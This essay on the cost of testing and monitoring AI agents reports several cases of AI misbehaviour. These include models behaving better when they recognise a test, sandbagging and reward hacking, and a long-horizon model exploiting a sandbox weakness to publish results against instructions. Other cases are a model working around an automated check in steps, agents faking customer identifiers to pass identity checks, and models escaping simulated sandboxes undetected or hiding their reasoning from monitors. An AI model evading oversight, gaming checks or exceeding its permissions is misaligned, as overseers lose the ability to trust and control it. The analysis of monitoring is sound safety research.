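Testers can save a great deal on static tests, in which a model answers one question at a time. A 2022 project at Stanford University spent roughly $100,000 to run 42 kinds of test on 30 models. Other researchers later found that the project could have produced nearly the same ranking with between a hundredth and a two-hundredth of the computation. Another group used 100 questions to estimate the score on a 14,000-question test to within about 2 percent.

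Agent tests allow much smaller savings. The best method Hugging Face describes keeps only the tasks that agents have passed 30 to 70 percent of the time, and cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each task is a long run whose outcome depends partly on chance, and a tester can't tell from the first few steps how it will end.

Nobody has a general way to reduce the computing needed for tests that involve training a model. The Well, a collection of physics simulations for machine learning, is an extreme case. Training one model takes 12 hours on one graphics chip, but testing a new design means training it with five settings on each of 16 datasets, which takes 960 hours, or 80 times as much computing.

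These shortcuts preserve rankings, which aren't what a company most needs before a release. The tasks they remove first are those that every earlier model passed, because those tasks don't help rank models. But a new model might do something dangerous on one of them.

### Longer tasks take more tokens

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how the computation an agent needs depends on the length of the task. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking exercises, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would take. The number of tokens followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

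AISI's own round figures imply a much steeper rise: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Going from a minute to an hour, an exponent of 1 would mean 60 times as many tokens, while a thousandfold increase implies an exponent of about 1.7. Even if "thousands" means 9,000 and "millions" means 1 million, the exponent is 1.15. AISI described the detailed analysis behind its exponent as forthcoming, so the discrepancy is unexplained.

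The choice of data may be part of the reason. The plot leaves out tasks that every agent failed, and agents with a limited budget are most likely to run out of tokens on long tasks. If the missing tasks are mostly long and expensive, the plotted curve is too flat.

AISI's time horizons also suggest a steeper rise. They are for hacking tasks at an 80 percent chance of success, where METR's headline figure uses 50 percent. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. That is 20 times the tokens for 7 times the task length, an exponent of about 1.5. This exponent reflects what a model can do dependably, while the other comes from the cheapest success by any agent. A company that has to know how dependable a model is may therefore face the steeper rise.

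A small budget can make a capable model look safe. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. About 8 percent of its shorter exercises fell only to agents with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed budget understates them by more each year. (Extra tokens don't help everywhere. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI thinks they help most where an agent can check its own work.)

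If tokens cost $2 per million on average, a 2.5-million-token attempt costs $5 and a 50-million-token attempt costs $100. AISI mentions a benchmark on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, which would cost up to $2,000 per attempt at that price.

None of this raises the checking ratio by itself. An agent that needs 50 million tokens to do a job in a test needs about as many to do the same job for a customer, so the costs of test runs and productive runs rise together. The ratio can rise if a company needs more tests for each productive run, or if people have to do more work to design and grade those tests.

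### Timing people on long tasks

Human work already limits how quickly METR can test a model. METR runs each task six times, and all the runs could in theory finish in about a day. But the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to review suspicious runs. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens.

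Before any of this, METR has to measure how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them mostly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and averages the times of those who succeed. This is expensive even for tasks that take a day. RE-Bench, an earlier METR benchmark, has seven research engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each. According to Hugging Face, one pass by an agent costs $140 to $840 in computing, while the human comparison involved 71 attempts by experts. If each attempt took the full eight hours and the experts were paid $100 an hour, the attempts cost $56,800.

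Testers can reuse human times for every later model, but the tasks don't stay useful long enough to make those times cheap. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls even its expanded task suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models solve almost everything in it. METR (2026) puts the long-run doubling time of the time horizon at 196 days. At that rate, the tasks at the edge of what models can do get about 13 times longer in two years. The human hours needed to time each task grow just as fast, and experts' hourly rates don't fall to offset this.

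If a task takes an expert a month, or about 167 hours, three attempts at $100 an hour cost about $50,000, and fifty such tasks cost $2.5 million. The results take at least a month to arrive, and a better model may be out by then. Some experts will also fail, and METR doesn't use failed attempts in its averages.

METR relies more on guesses for long tasks than for short ones. Cotra, who works at METR, cites this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) as one reason the latest estimates are so noisy. METR's task suite also has far fewer long tasks than short ones. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This is why METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

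Time horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's experts were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more certain than any single model's time horizon, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know that model's horizon.

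METR published results from a newer set of tasks on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results as evidence of how much public models could speed up AI research, and warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

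One of the open-ended tasks was to design a new test for AI models. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. If that remains true, people will have to keep designing the tests while AI systems saturate them faster and faster. Open-ended tasks also need people to grade the results, so human time adds to the cost of every run.

### What a reliability claim costs

A model that succeeds half the time on a task may be impressive, but many decisions depend on failures that are much rarer. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each task. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. For small p, the borderline is

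$n \approx \dfrac{3}{p}$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Turned around, n tests without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

The table gives the cost at the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run and at PaperBench's $475 per paper.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests, all passed | Cost at $1.84 per run | Cost at $475 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $142,500 |
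| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $1.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $14 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $1.4 billion |

These are minimum costs. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to about 4.7/p, or 474 for a failure rate of 1 in 100. The table also covers only tests in which a program can recognize every failure. If a person had to spend five minutes checking each run, 3 million runs would take 250,000 hours, or $25 million at $100 an hour.

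The tests also have to be independent, so repeating the same tasks isn't enough. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of task that makes up 1 percent of its work. A suite of 50 tasks has about a 60 percent chance of including none of that kind, in which case rerunning the suite wouldn't reveal the failure.

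METR says in a note on the limits of time horizons that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The original study had only about 170 tasks in total. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks be broken or unfair. If 2 percent were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent time horizon would be zero.

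The rule also shows how the number of tests needed grows with use. Suppose people will use a model N times and can tolerate F failures in total. The failure rate has to be below F/N, so testers need 3N/F tests. For a billion uses and a thousand tolerable failures, that is 3 million tests, or 0.3 percent of the number of uses. If people can tolerate only one failure, testers need 3 billion tests, three times the number of uses. For a catastrophe that should have at most a 1 percent chance of happening even once, they would need 300 times as many tests as uses.

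If people tolerate a fixed number of failures, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to use, so the growth exponent is 1. The exponent is below 1 if people tolerate more failures as use expands, as they do with typing mistakes, and above 1 if they tolerate fewer because AI systems have taken over more dangerous work.

### Forecasting rare failures from fewer runs

Testers can sometimes estimate a tiny failure rate without waiting for failures. One method, which engineers use to study rare breakdowns, splits a failure into stages. Suppose an agent does serious harm only if it takes three bad steps in a row, and each has a 1 percent chance once the previous one has happened. All three then happen about once in a million runs.

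The testers run the agent 10,000 times and save its state in the roughly 100 runs where it takes the first bad step. They start 10,000 new runs from those states, save the states where it takes the second bad step, and start 10,000 more runs from there to measure how often it takes the third. Multiplying the three rates gives the overall failure rate, with a typical error of about 17 percent if the saved states are representative. This takes 30,000 runs, while running the agent from the beginning every time would take about 34 million for the same precision. However, the method measures only the route to failure that the testers had in mind.

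Language models allow another shortcut, because a tester can calculate how likely a model was to give a particular reply even if it didn't give it. A model may give no dangerous replies to a thousand prompts, but it may have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving one to the worst prompt. The tester measures how this worst-case chance rises as the number of prompts grows from ten to a hundred to a thousand, then extends the trend to the number that users will send. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

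These forecasts assume that the trend continues and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. A model with a hidden trigger phrase would break both assumptions, because the tested prompts would show no sign of the behavior. AISI is working on the related problem of using cheaper runs to predict what a model could do with a very large token budget.

### When the model recognizes the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in real use. METR's progress report says that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better when they know.

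Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognize a test. If it recognizes 90 percent of 3,000 tests, only the other 300 reveal anything, and a clean record shows that the failure rate at work is below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes 99.9 percent, only three tests count, which is far too few to support a useful claim. In general, if the model recognizes a share r of the tests, the number needed rises to

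$\dfrac{3}{p \times (1 - r)}$

Testers rarely know r, so they can't simply run enough extra tests to compensate. The tests a model fails to recognize may also be unlike its real work.

Tests of ability have a similar problem, since a model could deliberately do badly on them. METR has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance in its tests. It is also considering highly realistic simulations, though it doesn't know whether these are feasible. Another option it is considering is to use a model's reasoning or internal activity to detect when the model suspects it is being tested.

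Making tests more realistic would add to the cost of each one. If an engineer needs ten hours at $100 an hour to make one situation convincing, building 300 situations would cost $300,000. Running them would cost $550 at the leaderboard's average price.

### Cheaper ability, more expensive models

The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combined test results with historical token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 per year on graduate-level science questions and about 12 on competition mathematics. The estimate for fixing problems in real software was also about 5, but it was based on so few models that the data are consistent with no improvement.

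An earlier estimate, from Cottier (2025) in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, was much higher, at 9-fold to 900-fold per year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap partly to token use. They compare the cost of completing a whole benchmark because a newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Both trends can hold at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the cost of the best score rises tenfold. The 3- to 18-fold range is rough because only about five to seven models set a record on each benchmark.

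Matching an old test score therefore gets cheaper over time, but testing the newest models gets more expensive. Suppose a round of tests on this year's best models costs $40,000. At these rates, matching their scores next year would cost about $3,300 to $8,000, while running the same tests on next year's best models would cost $120,000 to $720,000. The newest models also cost more to use, so these trends don't imply that testing will take a larger share of spending on AI work.

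Falling prices create a different problem for claims about what a model can't do. An attack that costs $10,000 in tokens today may be too expensive for most criminals, but if the price falls tenfold per year, it will cost $100 in two years. To find out now what ordinary users will be able to do then, testers have to spend 100 times as much per attempt as those users would. Cottier estimated in 2025 that thorough and timely testing would cost perhaps millions of dollars per year. A company that runs a model on its own computers can test it again later and tighten its safeguards, but it can't take back the model's parameters once it has released them.

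### A small share of the training budget

A round of tests is cheap compared with training. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million and calls the cost of evaluation a "rounding error" in comparison. The $320,000 version of the leaderboard comes to about $36,000 for each of the nine models, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the cost of training. The $36,000 excludes the laboratory's own testing and the salaries of the people who design tests and study the results.

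At $1.84 per run, verifying a strong reliability claim, such as a failure rate below one in a million, would cost between 5.5 and 11 percent as much as training the model. At PaperBench's price per run, it would cost 14 to 28 times as much as training, and the tests would still cover only one kind of task.

Outside testers have much smaller budgets than the companies that build the models. According to Hugging Face, running six models through PaperBench three times each would cost more than $150,000. University groups rarely have that much to spend on testing, so the companies could end up producing most of the reliable results about their own models.

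Secret test material can cost more than computing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder hacking test using serious software flaws that nobody has published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against governments for it. A set of 300 would cost $15 million to $30 million, and each flaw would lose much of its value as a test once someone published it.

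### Days instead of weeks

Time may be scarcer than money before a release. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get far less time to study a model, in some cases days instead of weeks. METR's standard procedure takes at least one to two weeks, so a tester with only a few days has to skip part of it. The human review of suspicious runs is easy to cut short because it can't start until there are runs to review.

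Spending more doesn't always make testing faster. Testers often share a single connection to the unreleased model, with a limit on how many tokens they can use per minute. If the limit is 2 million, 300 tests of 50 million tokens each take more than five days, and 3,000 take more than seven weeks. The steps within a long task also have to run in order. An agent that writes 10 million tokens one after another, at 100 per second, needs about 28 hours however many computers the tester has.

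Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan blames both the short testing periods and the limited access on companies cooperating only voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, cheaper tests alone won't fix the problem, because a company could still release a model before the evaluators finished.

Testing before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that outside evaluators should test models during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm before its release.

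Testing the versions of a model saved during training would multiply the number of tests. One open research project saved 154 versions of each of its 16 small models, and Hugging Face cites a finding that testing all the saved versions of a model can cost more than training it. The share would be smaller for a leading model, where testing 100 versions at $36,000 each would cost $3.6 million, or between 3.6 and 7.2 percent of the training cost. However, developers would have to pause training and wait for the results if they wanted to act on them before continuing.

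## What it costs to monitor agents at work

Unlike testing before release, monitoring continues for as long as agents work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is usually another AI system, so whoever runs the agents has to pay for the monitor's computing as well as the agents'.

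### OpenAI's 20 percent

The clearest public figure for this cost is still OpenAI's August 2026 estimate, which put monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) being monitored. If agents use $1 million of inference compute, monitoring them costs about $200,000, a checking ratio of 0.2. OpenAI cautioned that the cost varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads.

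The system first runs small classifiers on the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they detect something worrying, the system sends the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power as the concern grows. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

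OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A harmful run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection, long enough for an agent to write 360,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second.

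OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, lists four automated layers of monitoring: activation-probe classifiers, a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. Human responders come after these. OpenAI also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which adds to the cost of monitoring.

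OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Coverage had been narrower earlier. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks that summer. They estimated that 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic from the strongest models was eligible for monitoring. One gap, which OpenAI fixed during the review, had left about 10 percent of the eligible traffic from its internal coding agents unmonitored from May to July.

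The total cost of monitoring depends on how much work is monitored. If monitoring costs 20 percent as much as the work it covers, and it covers three quarters of all work, it costs 15 percent as much as all the work. Extending it to everything raises the cost of monitoring by a third, but the published figure stays at 20 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't work out its total spending on monitoring. A spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it.

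### Why the bill depends on suspicion

An invented split shows how stages can add up to 20 percent. Suppose the classifiers cost 1 percent as much as the work they watch. They send a tenth of the work to a reviewer that uses as much computing as the agent did (100 percent), and a hundredth of the work goes on to an investigator that uses nine times as much (900 percent). The total is

$1\% + (0.1 \times 100\%) + (0.01 \times 900\%) = 20\%$

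The table shows what happens when more of the work has to go to the later stages.

| Work reaching the reviewer | Work reaching the investigator | Total monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 20% | 2% | 39% |
| 50% | 5% | 96% |
| 100% | 10% | 191% |

The cost depends almost entirely on how often the classifiers flag something as suspicious, so a more accurate classifier can save a lot. Making the classifiers cheaper to run would save almost nothing. If agents learn to misbehave in ways that look ordinary, the company has to lower the threshold for suspicion, and the cost rises toward the figure in the bottom row.

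One way to monitor agents is to have a second language model read every transcript. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) calls this slow and prohibitively expensive, and cites an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that involved 481 million transcripts. If each had only 2,000 tokens, reading them all once at $2 per million tokens would cost about $1.9 million, and some transcripts run to millions of tokens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in recommending classifiers that read a model's internal activity, but this estimate supports its claim about expense. Goodfire also found that such classifiers caught some reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed.

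The same research shows that stages stop saving money when models cheat often. Three of the most capable open models cheated in 50 to 96 percent of their runs on three benchmarks, so even a perfect classifier would have flagged at least half of the runs.

When misbehavior is rare, false alarms become the main expense of monitoring. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several models look for misbehavior in agent transcripts that people had already labeled. With the threshold set so that 5 percent of runs without misbehavior triggered an alarm, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Thresholds that caught more misbehavior also produced more false alarms.

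Suppose agents complete a million runs a month, of which 100 are bad, and an auditor catches 80 of those but also raises about 50,000 false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the work takes about 4,200 hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $417,000, or $5,200 per bad run caught. If the agents then improve and only ten runs a month are bad, the number of false alarms hardly changes and each catch costs $52,000. Further AI stages can dismiss most false alarms before a person sees them, but this helps only if they don't also dismiss the alarms about bad runs. Hall and Thompson consider today's auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

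### Pauses and delays

The 20 percent figure excludes lost research time. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. In mid-August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

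The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that August lasted about 4 percent of a year, although the chips may have done other work in the meantime. The hold on the largest planned run had no fixed end. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defenses, including offline environments. These delays made time for better isolation and for evidence that the models were well behaved, as well as for monitoring, so they can't simply be added to the 20 percent.

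Government testers at AISI also had to pause their riskiest evaluations after their own agents acted against real people during a hacking evaluation. The pause lasted until they had tightened internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reconsidered how they design the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that most evaluations could resume. Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause as long as its existing safeguards held. How much delay a company accepts depends partly on how much evidence it requires before continuing.

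### Checking every action before it happens

OpenAI's system usually raises an alarm after the agent has acted. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests a stricter arrangement, in which a verifier checks each action before the agent takes it. The agents handled 50 airline and 115 retail customer service tasks, with rules such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. When the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it, with up to three attempts per turn. After that, the last proposal went through anyway, and the researchers counted any violation that resulted.

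The agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents that acted directly, an overhead of 100 to 180 percent, compared with OpenAI's 20 percent. Not all of this overhead comes from checking, because the agents with a verifier also had a separate planning step that the others lacked.

The extra tokens did little to help agents complete tasks within the rules. The verifier blocked forbidden actions in up to 94 percent of episodes, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without breaking a rule. At that rate, each task done properly takes at least 40 to 56 times as many tokens as one run by an unchecked agent. After a block, agents succeeded at most 21 percent of the time, and almost never on the more complex retail tasks. Many of the apparent successes broke the rules, mostly because the agent had made up a customer's identifier to get past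 the identity check.

Sah and colleagues used two small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the same model served as planner, agent and verifier. Current leading agents would recover from a block far more often. The experiment still shows that monitoring can take human time that a token count doesn't include, even when the monitor is right. A block prevents harm, but the work still has to be done, and a person must take over if the agent can't recover by itself.

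### What more computing buys

A company can also spend more on each check. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study of models from the GPT-5 generation, measured what that achieves. They scored monitors by multiplying two rates:

$\text{score} = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}$

A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheating and clears 95 percent of honest runs scores 0.855. One that flips a coin scores 0.25. One that clears every run scores zero, although it would almost always be right if cheating were rare.

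The researchers built situations in which they could infer the agent's behavior, so that they would know the correct answers. In one, the agent gets an impossible programming task. If its code passes the tests anyway, the agent must have tampered with something, and the monitor should find the evidence.

Monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final answers performed moderately. Those that saw only the chain of thought did significantly better, and those that saw everything generally did best. Letting a weak monitor think for longer improved its detection of a stronger agent's behavior, and the improvement was steeper when it could read the chain of thought. Losing access to readable reasoning would therefore worsen detection at any given budget and reduce the improvement from additional spending.

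Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor. A company can therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can often come close to the larger one's ability, but it uses more computing overall. Guan, Wang and colleagues call this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

Suppose a large model does a job for $100 and a small one does it for $130. Monitoring adds 20 percent, which brings the totals to $120 and $156. If the small model is chosen for the sake of oversight, the whole $36 difference is a cost of oversight, but only $6 of it would appear in a monitoring budget. The other $30 would look like an ordinary production cost. The ratio of monitoring cost to production cost is therefore misleading, because it is 0.2 for both models. Using a small model is also impossible for work that only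 the largest models can do.

### Watching a whole run

Monitoring gets harder as agents work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods, the same model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only internally.

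In another case, an automated check blocked the model, which then got around it in a series of steps. A monitor that evaluates each action separately can approve every step and miss their combined effect. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can halt a session for the user to review. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has kept tuning it to interrupt users less.

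Checking the whole trajectory at every step can require reading many more tokens than checking single actions. In a run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads each step once reads a million tokens. A monitor that rereads the trajectory so far after every step reads about 500 million. If the run is ten times as long, the first monitor reads ten times as much and the second reads a hundred times as much, so the second monitor's growth exponent is 2.

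Engineers can avoid most of this repeated work. A monitor can store its calculations on earlier steps, as agents commonly do with their own history. It can also reread the run only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which keeps the total number of steps read below twice the length of the run at the last check. But the gaps between checks keep growing, so the agent may complete the last half of the run without a full review.

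When monitoring fails, someone has to reconstruct what happened. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on tokens, or about $300 per transcript, and that OpenAI had to raise its limit from 40 million tokens per minute to 400 million. METR still warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable and that one of them often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was investigating.

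### Whether the same money will keep buying the same assurance

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 study for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, examines the four sources of evidence that current oversight relies on: a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, its actions, and its messages to other agents. AISI's summary of the study, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode. It counts more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, companies might adopt models that reason entirely in their internal state, leaving no text for a monitor to read.

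The experts disagreed about whether such designs will take over, and about whether watching actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm without readable reasoning. In a separate note, Jordan Taylor, the study's lead author, gave the personal view that oversight is "pretty decent" for now, but suspects that overseers are playing on "easy-mode".

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that by December many of the properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. When a model does a task this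 way, a monitor that reads the chain of thought has no written reasoning to check.

Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models do it unprompted. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored, so monitoring can reduce the evidence it depends on.

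AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64 percent of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all episodes. The newest model tested, which AISI identified only by a code name, escaped undetected in 32 percent of its attempts. These results show that watching actions alone gives less assurance than it did with earlier models, but a monitor with access to the reasoning might have caught more escapes.

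*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Pachocki and colleagues (2026), examines what can make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. If they are right, the decline in monitorability is partly a by-product of the improvements that companies are paying for.

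*Monitoring Monitorability* was less pessimistic, finding that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. The two studies measured different things, since a model may be able to hide its reasoning but rarely do so. But newer models have also been less monitorable. OpenAI reported a significant drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors.

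Suppose one review used to miss 15 percent of bad runs and now misses 45 percent. Two independent reviews would miss about 20 percent and three about 9 percent, so matching the old miss rate would take three reviews instead of one. If 20 percent of bad runs now fool every available reviewer, no number of reviews would match the old rate.

Traditional security can help as well as more reviewing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats monitors as one safeguard alongside it. In the paper's escape tests, the monitor caught almost all the escapes that involved the most complicated actions. This suggests that a stronger sandbox, which leaves an agent no simple way out, could make the same monitor more effective without raising its computing costs.

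## Proof checkers, specifications and human review

A monitor estimates whether an agent behaved well, and the estimate can be wrong. When the work is a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can determine whether every step is valid, no matter who wrote the proof or why. This kind of work takes the least effort to check, and the hard part is deciding what to prove.

### How a proof assistant works

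Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura created the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). In Lean, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

In Lean, proving that a number n is even requires a number k with n = 2k. A proof that the square of every even number is even is a function that takes n and k and returns 2k², along with a demonstration that n² is twice that number. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs, confirms that the function returns the right kind of evidence for every n, without trying particular numbers.

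Everything outside the kernel can be unreliable. If an AI system writes a bad proof, the kernel rejects it.

Formal proofs used to take a lot of work to write because they include steps that a mathematician would skip. A commenter on the blog *Computational Complexity* reported that some formal proofs about computation were around 1,000 times as long as the human versions. AI systems now write these proofs. Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem around the start of September 2026, and the blog's author, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, remarked that it drew little attention.

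### Finding a proof and checking it

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has a real part of 1/2, except for the zeros at the negative even numbers.

Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from October 6 to November 16, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code. Williams points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the code's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing the search took, an omission that Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann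 hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) considers central to the story.

Checking the steps took minutes. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. That is about 37 thread-hours for the first and 3.5 for the second. At 5 cents per thread-hour, the slower check costs less than $2. If the search had cost only $10,000, the checking ratio would be about 0.0002. (This leaves out compiling the code and exporting the proof as a 62-gigabyte file. Lean's own kernel, which uses a single thread, also takes many hours.)

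Machine checking sometimes takes more computation than this. A week earlier, another Lean project had confirmed the hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 100 million. That took 240 million lines of code, including comments and blank lines, and more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer, according to project figures quoted in a post by theHigherGeometer (2026). Alpöge's proof covers all those zeros and the infinitely many above them. Checking takes little computation only if the producer has found a general argument, as with the invariants that prove a system safe without a search of its states.

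### Bugs in the checker

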